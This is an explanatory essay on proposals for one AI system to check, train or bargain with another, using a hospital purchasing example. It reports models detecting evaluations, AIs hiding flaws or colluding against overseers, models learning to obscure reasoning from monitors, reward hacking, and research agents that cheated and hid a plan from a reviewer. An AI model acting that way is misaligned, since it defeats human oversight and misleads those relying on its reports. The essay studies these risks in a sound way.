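# Using one AI system to moderate another's values: the proposals and the case for scepticism

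## What it would mean for one AI to moderate another

Moderating one AI system with another means adding a partner system that balances, corrects or restrains the first. People propose this when they doubt the first system's values and expect it to cause outcomes its developers or users don't want if left alone. Software companies already use one version daily to review code. Some other versions exist mainly in laboratory experiments and theory.

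### How a model comes to have values

An AI model is a computer program that learns from data how to turn inputs into outputs. The models behind today's chatbots consist of layers of simple connected units, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Developers train a model by running it on examples and adjusting the weights when it makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio and picks up general knowledge. Post-training then refines the model, often through reward, in which software scores its outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Developers can also turn the model into an AI agent, which takes actions as well as answering questions,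 by giving it tools, such as a web browser and a memory, and software that lets it plan over many steps.

Developers shape a model's values indirectly, by choosing the examples and rewards used in training, which produces lasting tendencies. Here, "values" means the tendencies that determine which outcomes a system brings about when it has a choice, regardless of how it describes itself. Using the word does not imply that the system has feelings. A system is misaligned when its values or goals differ from the ones its developers or users intended. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which the company uses in training its Claude models, describes at length the values it wants them to have. But Anthropic concedes that training is "still far from perfect" and that a given version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values.

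Identifying a model's values afterwards is also hard, because the weights are a vast set of numbers and researchers still understand little of what goes on inside. Early studies asked models survey questions, but stated preferences often diverge from behaviour. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes how recent work has turned to recording what models choose.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compared the reasons AIs gave for their choices with the patterns in those choices. Each AI chose between two options, such as two drugs, graded low, medium or high on efficacy, safety and two other attributes, and named the attribute that mattered most. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each AI's choices on 400 such problems per theme, then tested it on 100 new ones. It predicted about 80% of the choices, so the choices followed a pattern. But the attribute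 the AI named matched the one the statistical model identified as decisive only 61% of the time, and 57% for drugs. These figures are rough, because the statistical model is itself a reconstruction and the AIs were fairly small, but they still give a buyer reason to doubt an AI's account of why it preferred one drug to another.

Tests also have a weakness, because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, cites an evaluation of Claude 4.6 by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. The model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo concluded the results of its evaluation could not offer reliable evidence of alignment.

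### Why people turn to a second AI

People could tolerate doubtful values in an AI system if they had time to review everything it did. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), they cannot do this when an agent acts faster than a person can review or works outside the reviewer's expertise.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents the first of these at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they merged each month, and about ten months later they had. By then each reviewer was handling roughly twice as many changes. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rates of reverted changes and later fixes stayed flat, so the code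 got no worse on those measures, but an approval without comment doesn't show how closely anyone read the change.

Anthropic also now has an automated Claude reviewer that reads proposed code changes before they merge. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged that May, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up. According to the company's retrospective analysis, an automated review of this kind would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic attributes those bugs to its engineers, so the figure doesn't measure how well Claude catches its own mistakes.

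The other reason comes from human institutions, which have long used mutual checks for safety. For example, the person who orders goods is often not the person who approves the payment, and a court hears both sides. Code review began in the same spirit, with one developer writing the code and another providing what *The End of Code Review* (2026) calls "an independent check".

Holden Karnofsky, who later contributed to Anthropic's constitution, gave the clearest sympathetic account of the AI version in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He borrows an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, another writer on AI risk, in which an eight-year-old has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, without CVs or references. Some applicants want to help, but others want only to please the child or siphon off the money. The child can't tell a good business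 plan from a bad one, but might get the candidates to evaluate and criticise each other, and would then need to verify only basic facts to know whom to hire. Karnofsky calls this hope "AI checks and balances".

The scheme doesn't require any of the AIs to be honest, but each needs a reason to expose the others, which Karnofsky would create through training. Developers would reward one AI for answers that people rate highly, and an auditor AI for compelling arguments that a highly rated answer is misleading. His most concrete example is computer security, where an AI with goals of its own might find a software flaw and keep it secret until it became useful. An AI rewarded only for revealing and patching flaws has much less reason to hide them, especially if several such systems compete and each scores well only by finding flaws the others missed.

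Karnofsky presents all this as a hope and acknowledges its weak points. The systems might coordinate against the people they serve. He also thinks it "genuinely uncertain" whether an eight-year-old could work out the truth if one adult accused another of deceiving the child.

### Four jobs for a partner

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to order supplies, and the agent's developers rewarded it too heavily for saving money during training. The hospital needs infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate. Make A costs a third less than make B, but B has a better record of sounding its alarm when a tube blocks. The hospital's doctors would choose B, while the agent would choose A. The agent would also favour savings across thousands of other orders, many of which would be defensible on their own. So the hospital pairs it with a second AI that gives more weight to patient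 safety.

The partner could share the decision. Both systems score each pump out of ten, and the hospital buys the one with the higher average. If the agent gives pump A nine and pump B six, while the partner gives A four and B eight, B wins with an average of 7 to A's 6.5. The hospital could instead require both systems to agree, which gives the partner a veto. Under either rule, the agent still scores the pumps as it did before.

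The partner could instead train the agent before it places any real orders. The agent drafts thousands of practice orders, the partner scores each one, and the training software adjusts the agent's weights to make drafts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A model that supplies such scores is called a reward model. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a well-known related method, Constitutional AI, as replacing continuous human judgement with written principles and feedback from an AI. If the training succeeds, the agent prefers make B unprompted and the hospital can stop using the partner.

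A partner that acts as a checker leaves the choice to the agent but reads the order and the agent's justification before anything goes to the supplier. If it finds the alarm records, it can still approve the purchase, criticise it, or report it to the head of purchasing. *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes a variant in which the second system advises a person directly. While one AI tries to persuade somebody, a "warden" model follows the conversation and after each turn either sends that person a private message or stays silent. At the hospital, the warden would advise a manager whom the agent was trying to persuade to choose make A.

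In a debate, the agent argues for make A and the partner for make B, and a judge decides between them. The judge may be a person or another model, and each debater is rewarded for convincing the judge. This is attractive because the judge only has to assess the arguments, not do the underlying task. A head of purchasing who knows nothing about alarm circuits is in the position of Karnofsky's eight-year-old, but her prospects are better because she can open a failure report once the partner has told her which page to read.

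Real systems can combine these roles. For example, when a checker's verdicts are also used as training scores, the checker is a trainer too.

### Changing values and restraining conduct

The arrangements differ in what they do to the agent itself. The Singapore Consensus defines alignment as creating or modifying an AI so that it meets the intended behaviour, goals and values, and control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where necessary. A trainer attempts alignment, while a partner that shares decisions or reviews orders exercises control and leaves the agent's weights unchanged. Debate is harder to classify, because the reward for convincing a judge does change the debaters. But that reward is for persuasion, and an agent could become better at arguing for cheap pumps without coming to prefer safe ones.

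A system that behaves well only while something watches it has not had its values moderated. Suppose the checker breaks down over a weekend when the agent has a batch of pumps to order. If the agent still buys make B when nothing stops it from buying make A, its values have changed. If it goes back to make A, the checker had only been restraining it.

The two agents look identical on every weekday. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean but had an unusually sophisticated operation for hiding his drug use. He pairs it with a King Lear problem, which is that someone's behaviour while you hold power over them is weak evidence of how they will behave once they hold power over you.

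Training has the same problem. The partner can score only the drafts it sees, so an agent may come to prefer safe pumps, or may learn only which orders the partner marks down. Either way, it would earn the same scores in training. According to the Singapore Consensus, training a system against a monitor's output also risks making the monitor less reliable. A model trained this way may learn to obscure its reasoning. A trainer can therefore aim to change an agent's values, but a good training record is weak evidence that it has succeeded.

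Restraint may be all the hospital needs. A patient on make B is equally safe whether the agent chose the pump or a checker forced the choice. But a restraining partner has to see every order that matters, recognise the bad ones and have the authority to stop them, for as long as the agent stays in service. Changed values would affect what the agent does even in cases that no partner ever saw, so they would be worth more but much harder to confirm.

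Anthropic asks Claude both to be broadly ethical and not to undermine human oversight. Its constitution puts not undermining oversight first, because training may have left flaws in Claude's values that people will need to find and correct. This hedge is sensible but odd, because respect for oversight is itself a value that the same imperfect training has to instil.

The hospital's partner came out of training like that too. The Singapore Consensus lists as a core research gap that "the alignment of overseer AIs is itself unverified", while developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies. This gap leads to the two main objections to the idea. The partner may go wrong on the same cases as the agent, and so approve the orders the hospital added it to stop. Or the two systems may cooperate and defeat the check people believed they had set up.

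## A partner with different values that shares the decisions

The most literal way to moderate an AI system's values is to have a second system with different values share its decisions, in the hope that their excesses cancel out. For the hospital with the cost-minded purchasing agent, the result depends on each system's values and on the rule for combining them.

### Averaging and voting

Suppose a single scale measures how a system trades savings against safety. Zero is the balance the hospital's doctors would choose. Positive numbers put too much weight on savings, and negative numbers put too much on safety. An agent at +3 and a partner at −3 average to 0, which matches the doctors' balance even though neither system is close to it. But an agent at +4 and a partner at +2 average to +3, which is further from zero than the partner is, so the hospital would do better to switch the agent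 off and let the partner decide alone.

An average is more accurate than both systems only when they err in opposite directions and the larger error is less than three times the smaller. Errors of +2 and −4 average to −1, which is closer to zero than either, but errors of +2 and −8 average to −3, which is worse than +2 alone. So whoever sets up the pair needs to know which way each system leans and roughly how far. A hospital that knew this might not need a partner, since it could correct the agent's scores directly. The lean may also change with the subject, so two systems could lean in opposite directions on pumps but both favour the cheap option on surgical gloves.

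Averaging also gives each system a reason to exaggerate. In the earlier example, pump B won with an average of 7 to pump A's 6.5. If the agent lowers its score for B from 6 to 4, B's average falls to 6 and the hospital buys A. The partner can do the same to A. If each system gives its preferred pump 10 and the other 0, both pumps average 5 and the hospital learns nothing from the scores. A plain vote leaves less room for exaggeration, but two voters can only agree or tie, so whoever breaks the ties makes every contested decision.

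In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes one possible way of giving an AI system its values, which is to build the system as an institution made up of several agents. The system's motivations then depend on those of its members and on how the institution organises them. A group under a strong dictator may behave as if it had the dictator's will, while a democratic group may behave as if its will were "a composite or average of the wills of its various constituents".

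The members can therefore check one another only as far as the organisation lets them, and a pair of AIs can drift towards dictatorship by one of them even if the voting rule stays the same. If the purchasing agent draws up the shortlist, it can leave make B off, and the partner's scores then affect only which of the cheap pumps is bought.

### A veto for each system

The hospital could instead buy only what both systems accept. A mutual veto blocks any order that at least one of them recognises as bad, so it doesn't rely on their errors cancelling out, but it can't stop a bad order that both accept. It can also end in deadlock if the agent rejects make B as too expensive and the partner rejects make A as too risky. Deadlock is often harmless when an AI is answering a question, but here a long deadlock would leave a ward short of pumps.

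*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) makes the veto a matter of degree. Its method combines k models, each of which assigns a probability to every possible output. In each round, the method picks a model at random and draws a candidate output from it. The chance of accepting the candidate is the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it, divided by the average over all k models. If the method accepts no candidate in R rounds, it abstains.

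The designers choose s and R. When s equals k, the two averages are the same, so the first candidate always passes and the result is a random pick from a random model. Lowering s makes the output safer and abstention more common.

In an example with two systems, s = 1 and R = 5, the agent would order make A 80% of the time and make B 20%, while the partner would always order make B. Because the partner would never order make A, no order for it can pass. Make B is the candidate in 60% of rounds and passes in a third of those, so each round has a 20% chance of producing an order. After five rounds, the hospital still has no order in about 33% of cases.

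The hospital doesn't need to know which of the two systems is safe, which is an advantage over averaging, but at least one of them must be. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), which builds on the method, describes a group in which safe models outnumber unsafe ones. A pair with one unsafe member can't meet that condition, so the hospital has to use the strictest setting and accept the deadlocks.

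The same paper proposes a variant that records acceptance probabilities after failed rounds, identifies models that are unsafe for a particular task and excludes them from the decision. With only two systems, a disagreement alone isn't enough to tell which one to exclude.

### Bargaining

Two systems that can block each other have a reason to make a deal. Suppose the hospital can ask a supplier for 100 units of improvement, which can go into faster delivery, a lower price or better alarms. One system values only faster delivery and the other values only a lower price. Each gains one unit for every unit of improvement that goes into what it values. If they fail to agree, both get nothing.

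The standard prediction is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, which is the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains. A party's gain is what it gets from the deal minus what it would have had without one. A 60–40 split gives a product of 2,400, while a 50–50 split gives 2,500, the largest possible. Speed and cost therefore get 50 units each, and the alarms get none.

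Moving ten units to the alarms would leave 45 for each system and cut the product to 2,025. Even without Nash's formula, patient safety gets nothing in any deal that the two systems couldn't both improve on, because they could split whatever the alarms received and both gain. The systems have different values and restrain each other, since neither gets all 100 units, but this protects only the things that at least one of them values.

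The split also depends on what each system could get without a deal. If the speed system could secure 20 units alone, the Nash solution would give it 60 and the cost system 40. Real bargaining may not reach this solution. If both systems hold out for 60 units, there is no deal. If one system can bind itself in advance to refuse anything below 99, the other must choose between one unit and none.

An obvious fix is to add a third system that values only alarms. If it too can block a deal, the Nash solution gives each value 33⅓ units. Patients are better off, but the pump is still unsafe if safety requires spending 60 units on alarms. The hospital also in effect sets the weight of each value when it decides how many systems will represent it. If it adds a second system that values only cost, cost gets 50 units, while speed and alarms get 25 each.

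Adding partners helps if someone already knows which values are missing and how much each should count. A hospital that adds partners at random may end up with three that prioritise cost and none that prioritise alarms. It would also have to confirm that a partner added for safety does value safety. Still, noticing that safety is missing is easier than writing a complete account of good purchasing into the agent, so a partner may be worth adding when people have found a particular gap. If they also know that 60 units is the safe minimum, they can impose it as a rule and let the two original systems bargain over the other 40.

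The economist Robin Hanson would rely mainly on rules of this kind. *Superintelligence 22*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes his argument that a mutually acceptable law matters more than agreement on the "right" values. He argues that someone choosing a country to live in looks for a place where they can prosper without much fear of theft or violence, and wouldn't go by surveys of the inhabitants' values. On this view, patients need rights that no deal between the two systems can override. Those rights would protect them in the pump case, but the protection would come from the law, which somebody still has to write and enforce, and little of it would come from the balance between the two systems' values.

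### Models built to oppose each other

Developers could also create the opposition through the rewards they use in training. One informal proposal, posted online for criticism, adds two models alongside the agent. A "Police" model reads the agent's inputs and outputs before they take effect, and earns a reward when it successfully punishes the agent, which in training means making the behaviour less likely. On its own, this model would punish everything and make the agent useless, so a "Defendant" model earns a reward by rewarding the agent for behaviour that isn't bad.

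When the two models give the same verdict, it stands. When they differ, a judge decides, and the model that got it wrong is penalised. Outputs that the process classes as bad never reach the user. The author would keep this process running after training, because a capable agent might still be dangerous.

On the earlier scale, this design deliberately puts one model at each end. That removes the risk of having two partners at +2 and +4, but the midpoint between two extremes is the right answer only by luck, so the judge's rulings have to set the standard. One critic objected that anyone who knew how to align the judge could align the agent the same way and skip the rest. The author replied that the judge is a person, except perhaps at the start of training, and that the two models are meant to save this person most of the reviewing.

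The reply answers the objection, but it relies heavily on the two models being right when they agree, because the judge never sees those cases. The models might agree because the behaviour is plainly fine or because neither noticed the problem. The design also assumes that opposite rewards will keep the models from cooperating, which the critic doubted.

### Managed misalignment

The most ambitious version of the idea uses many partners instead of one. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (*PNAS Nexus*), argue that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible and that people should manage misalignment rather than try to eliminate it. They propose "agentic neurodivergence", in which a population of AI agents with partly overlapping goals compete and cooperate. One agent might aim for the best overall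 outcome, while another follows rules and a third seeks the truth. The population has no central coordinator, since a coordinator would be one more agent to control. A press release from King's College London, the senior author's university, *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), describes the agents as "checking each other's extremes".

The impossibility claim rests on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. The paper assumes that a sufficiently general AI must be computationally universal, meaning that it could run any program if it had unlimited time and memory.

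The main argument in a 2025 preprint of the paper is that no general test can determine whether an AI agent's behaviour will settle down. For any program, an agent can be built that runs it internally, settles on one constant output if the program stops, and keeps changing its outputs if it never does. A general test for agents would therefore also reveal whether any given program stops, and Turing showed that no such test can exist. The preprint also draws on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any sufficiently expressive formal system contains true statements it cannot prove. It argues that any set of constraints on an AI would be another such system, with gaps of its own, so no finite stack of controls could guarantee full predictability.

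The halting argument is sound, but it is about whether an agent's outputs settle down, and an agent can settle on harmful outputs as firmly as on good ones. It also covers all conceivable agents at once, including ones built purely to run an awkward program. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) accepts that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but points out that developers may still be able to build a particular AI that is provably aligned. It recommends designs that always halt, because their alignment is then decidable, though the answer may still be that they are misaligned. So the proof rules out a universal test, but it doesn't show that every capable system is misaligned, or that the remaining misalignment would be large enough to matter.

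The proof also gives no reason to prefer many agents to one. If no combination of controls can guarantee an AI's behaviour, adding partners won't change that. The preprint concedes that the same proof makes steering an AI "equally impossible", yet a few pages later it concludes that the proof ensures people can steer AI, alone or with AI partners. The published paper keeps the second claim, saying that the same uncomputability lets people or friendly AIs counteract harmful actions. But a proof that an AI's behaviour is unpredictable in general can't also guarantee that attempts to counteract it will work.

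The preprint also argues for diversity on the grounds that the probability of all the agents turning harmful together falls exponentially as their number grows. If each of three agents has a 10% chance of turning harmful, and the chances are independent, all three do so 0.1% of the time. The preprint assumes independence by giving the agents unrelated objectives, although it later suggests that the similarities it reports between models may come from shared biases in their training data. Under the same assumptions, the chance that at least one of the three turns harmful is about 27%, up from 10% for a single agent. Whether three agents are safer than one depends on whether the other two would notice the harmful one and be able to stop it, which the calculation leaves out.

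The experiments might have filled this gap. The researchers ran ten debates on ethical questions, such as whether to restrict free speech to combat misinformation and how to stop the exploitation of nature "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". One set of debates used models that the paper calls proprietary, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, although Meta makes Llama's weights available for download. A human expert in AI ethics acted as provocateur in these debates. The other set used open models, with two small ones, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, as provocateurs. Models spoke in turn until a debate reached 50 comments, became repetitive or had lasted 45 minutes. The debates produced 1,029 comments.

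The researchers gave each comment a stability score and treated a sharp enough drop as a change of opinion. Meaning made up 40% of the score, and text complexity and emotional tone made up 30% each. Because 60% of the score reflected how a model expressed itself, a change of style could register as a change of opinion.

The proprietary models rarely shifted, and their comments fell into at most five clusters of meaning, while the open models shifted often and reached more than 12 clusters. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret this variety as resilience, because it keeps the group from converging on one harmful view. But a human provoked the proprietary models and two AIs provoked the open ones, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of openness. The researchers also report that the provocateurs pushed the open models towards riskier positions on topics such as euthanasia, and they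 acknowledge that uncontrolled divergence could itself produce misalignment.

The researchers analysed what the models wrote about ethical questions, so none of these measures shows whether one agent would stop another from carrying out a harmful plan. King's College London reports that the commercial models' rigidity made them harder to correct if they were already off course. This is an inference from the models' resistance to provocateurs who were trying to push them off course. Nobody started with a harmful model and tried to correct it. The open models were easier to move, but the experiment mostly moved them towards the contrarians. A hospital whose purchasing agent is easily persuaded by a safety-minded partner would have to worry that others could persuade the agent too.

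## A partner that shapes values during training

A partner that helps train the agent may change its values, whereas votes and vetoes only restrain it. AI companies already train models on feedback from other models, so there is more evidence about this arrangement than about shared decisions.

### Training on AI feedback

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) developed the method at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*, where they trained a chatbot to be less harmful without any human labels saying which answers were harmful. They began with a model trained only to be helpful, which might recommend an app to someone who asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi. They prompted it to criticise its own answer against a written principle, drawn at random from a list of 16, and then to rewrite the answer. They repeated this four times for each prompt and trained a second model on the rewritten answers.

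In the next stage, the second model writes two answers to the same prompt, and the partner, a teacher model, compares them using one of the principles. One principle asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The teacher answers a multiple-choice question, and the software records the probability it gives each option, so a close call counts for less than a clear one. Bai and colleagues collected 182,831 comparisons about harm this way and added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

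A reward model then learns to predict these verdicts by giving each answer a score. Under the standard formula, the probability that one answer beats another is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the first answer's score minus the second's. An answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Once trained, the reward model can score answers that the teacher has never compared.

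Finally, the training software adjusts the second model's weights to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer to it, and r is the reward model's score. The model in training, π, assigns a probability to every possible answer, and π₀ is the same model before this stage. E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the answers that π gives. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average, over the answers that π gives, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. The weight λ sets how heavily this movement is penalised.

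Suppose the agent starts out ordering make A 80% of the time and make B 20%, and the reward model gives A a score of 4 and B a score of 8. If λ is 1, the quantity is largest when the agent orders make B 93% of the time. If λ is 4, it is largest when the agent orders make B only 40% of the time, so the agent still usually buys the cheap pump. A strong penalty therefore preserves the agent's old preferences along with its useful skills.

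Bai and colleagues asked paid raters to chat with pairs of models and pick the better answers. At a given level of helpfulness, the model trained on AI feedback came out less harmful than models trained on human labels. The comparison somewhat favoured this model, because the researchers told the raters to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. People also played a large part in the training. They wrote the principles, in what Bai and colleagues call a "fairly ad hoc" way, and supplied the helpfulness labels.

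Anthropic's current constitution for Claude is much longer than those 16 principles, and the training methods have changed too. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) describes two methods now used for much of post-training. One is to have a language model score the answers. The other is group relative policy optimisation, in which the model in training writes several answers to one prompt, perhaps eight, and is trained to make those that score above the group's average more likely. A partner can supply these scores directly, without a separate reward model.

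In its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind aims for feedback of this kind to be as good as the verdict of a person who understood all the AI's reasons for an output and had unlimited ability to reflect on them. One way to get closer to this standard would be to have two copies of a model debate by pointing out flaws in each other's work, and then train on the resulting verdicts.

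### When the score stops tracking quality

A reward model only estimates how good an answer is, so training a model to score highly produces good answers but also answers that the reward model overrates. When Bai and colleagues trained their models for too long, for example, some replies to harmful prompts became overly harsh, and others included stock lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

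Part of the problem is noise, which slows progress but doesn't reverse it. If random error accounts for half the variation in scores, on average only half of any gain in score is real. Training does more damage when it pushes a model towards answers unlike any that the reward model learned from. Suppose that in the hospital's practice orders, longer justifications happened to accompany safer choices. The reward model learns to treat length as a good sign, so the agent learns to write longer justifications, even past the point where extra length has any connection with safety.

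Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this unfolds. Human labels would have cost too much, so a large reward model took the place of people, and its score counted as the true quality. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, trained a language model against each of them, and tracked the true score along the way. It rose at first and later fell, following a curve that they fitted as:

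R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in true score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constant α controls the early gains, and β controls the later decline. Under this formula, the true score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance, the gain is back to zero, even though the smaller reward model's score has kept rising.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so training could go further before the true score fell. A KL penalty made training settle sooner but gave no better true score at any given distance, so in this setup it worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also calculated the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model during training. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, each with a new reward model, the final score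 rises by β · d · log k, provided that α and β stay the same.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, but the pattern has also appeared in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to methods that train a model directly on comparisons, so the problem remains even without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, cap the KL divergence at K instead of penalizing it, and find that the true gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. The smaller of log M and K therefore limits the gain. They tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons from a model with 70 billion weights, and it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. It also implies that the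 gain rises slowly with more feedback. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 41%.

AI feedback makes a million comparisons affordable, but all of them reflect the partner's judgments. Both teams used a model in place of people, so their curves show how far training departs from that model's judgments. Gao and colleagues point out that the labels can also differ from what people want, which their setup doesn't capture. If the hospital's partner undervalues alarms, more comparisons will only train the agent to reproduce that error more closely.

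### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher may also pass on traits unrelated to the training task. Cloud and colleagues reported this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the design and test how robust the effect is in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes anything other than numbers and separators. The researchers train a student model on the filtered lists and then ask it to name its favourite animal.

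The student sometimes chooses cats, even though its training data never mentioned them. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

Earlier work found that the effect depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting point. One proposed explanation is that making a model more likely to produce certain numbers unavoidably makes it more likely to produce certain unrelated words. A student built on the same base as its teacher would have the same accidental links, so imitating the teacher's numbers would also move it towards favouring the same animal.

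Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They got it with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model's weights, but it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instruction that came before the question. In one setup, the student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50% of answers when the instruction matched the one used in training, 20% with a different instruction, and 13% with none.

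A partner that only scores answers has much less room to influence the student, because the student never reads anything it writes. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a trait could still pass to the student. The student wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. The researchers then instructed a second copy of the same base model to love a particular animal, and picked the list whose likelihood under that model rose most because of the instruction. Training on these choices strengthened the student's preference for the animal, and reversing the choices weakened it. A second round of training sometimes amplified the effect, though the results weren't equally clear for every animal.

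Kim and Choi used ordinary scores and group relative policy optimisation. They ran 48 versions of the experiment, varying the student, the kind of text it wrote, the pair of animals and how they gave the scoring model its preference. In 17 of the 46 versions that passed a validity check, the student's preference moved reliably towards the scoring model's animal. When they removed only the part of the reward that differed between scoring models with different favourites, the movement stopped.

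The shifts were small. Kim and Choi cite a 7% change in the relative likelihood of two animal names, for example, and in several versions the student's actual choices barely changed. They detected no transfer when the scoring model came from another model family. But they report that scoring models that preferred undesirable traits, such as rudeness, could pass those on. These results give the hospital a modest reason to choose a partner from a different family, in addition to the concern that similar models share errors.

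### AI researchers that devise the training

A partner can also design the training while people set the standard. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this job to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 and chose ten known failures for them to work on, including deception, power seeking, reward hacking and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to improve a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. The agents could see one another's results and build on one another's code.

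A separate program scored each trained model on three to five public tests of the failure. The scores were combined so that a model had to improve on every test to score above zero, and any method that significantly damaged general ability was disqualified. The rules barred the agents from copying their own answers, or those of any larger model, into the training data. Most methods drew on the small model's own outputs, so the small models weren't simply absorbing Claude's values.

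For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers recruited 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. On the seven failures they worked on, the agents' best method beat the best human one. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while the human participants closed 20%. But the participants couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

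Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, but some had built training data that imitated a test, or had tried to hide a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. No cheating attempt became a reported result. Claude Opus 4.8 made the final check on suspected cases, so the count may exclude cheating that the model did not detect.

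*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a version of the study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. That is too strong, since a language model grades some of the tests and people still have to choose the tests. The paper is worded more carefully, and it acknowledges that the approach may not extend to failures that are hard to measure and that nobody has checked whether the fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks. A hospital could use automated researchers to stop its purchasing agent ignoring alarm records, but only if somebody had already noticed the problem and built a good test for it.

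### Who aligned the partner?

If the partner supplies the standard as well as the training, the proposal faces a regress. The argument assumes that a student's values can be no better than its teacher's, so the purchasing agent can end up with good values only if its partner already has them. But the partner was also trained, so it needed a good teacher too, and so did that teacher. Either the chain goes back forever, or at some point people trained a model well without such help. If they could do that, then on this argument they could train the purchasing agent themselves, without the partner.

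The opening premise is too strong. In the main Constitutional AI experiments, the teacher was a pretrained model that nobody had trained to be harmless, yet its judgments helped produce a less harmful student. A model can apply a written principle without being disposed to follow it, much as a dishonest accountant can mark an ethics exam. The teacher only needs to understand the principle and apply it faithfully. A weaker premise still holds, namely that training can't be relied on to remove a flaw that neither the teacher nor anyone else detects.

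People write the principles and supply some of the labels, but they may be able to vet a modest model thoroughly and still be unable to vet a much more capable one. Google DeepMind's researchers suggest bootstrapping, in which the previous generation of AI, already aligned, judges the next. Each model then has to assess only a somewhat more capable successor, so people don't have to vet the much more capable model themselves.

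The obvious worry is that errors build up from one generation to the next. Suppose each new generation adds errors on another 2% of cases and fixes none of the errors it inherits. Starting from no errors, the tenth handover leaves errors on 20% of cases. If each generation also finds and repairs a quarter of the errors it inherits, the error rate never rises above 8%. So whether bootstrapping works depends heavily on how many inherited errors the next round of training can find.

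In an online discussion of the DeepMind plan, a critic predicted that each model would be at most as well aligned as its predecessor, and probably less so. A defender replied that alignment could improve or worsen from one model to the next. A more capable model may be better at finding situations where a model would misbehave, so developers could train its successor on a wider range of them.

That reply works for errors that people can recognise when they see them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers errors that both people and AI agents miss. It argues that even if no AI sabotages the work, one generation's research on aligning the next could look compelling and still contain a critical mistake. Developers would then be confident that a misaligned model was aligned. Such mistakes could accumulate because nobody would notice and fix them. Successive models may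 also share a base, and hidden traits pass most easily between models that do.

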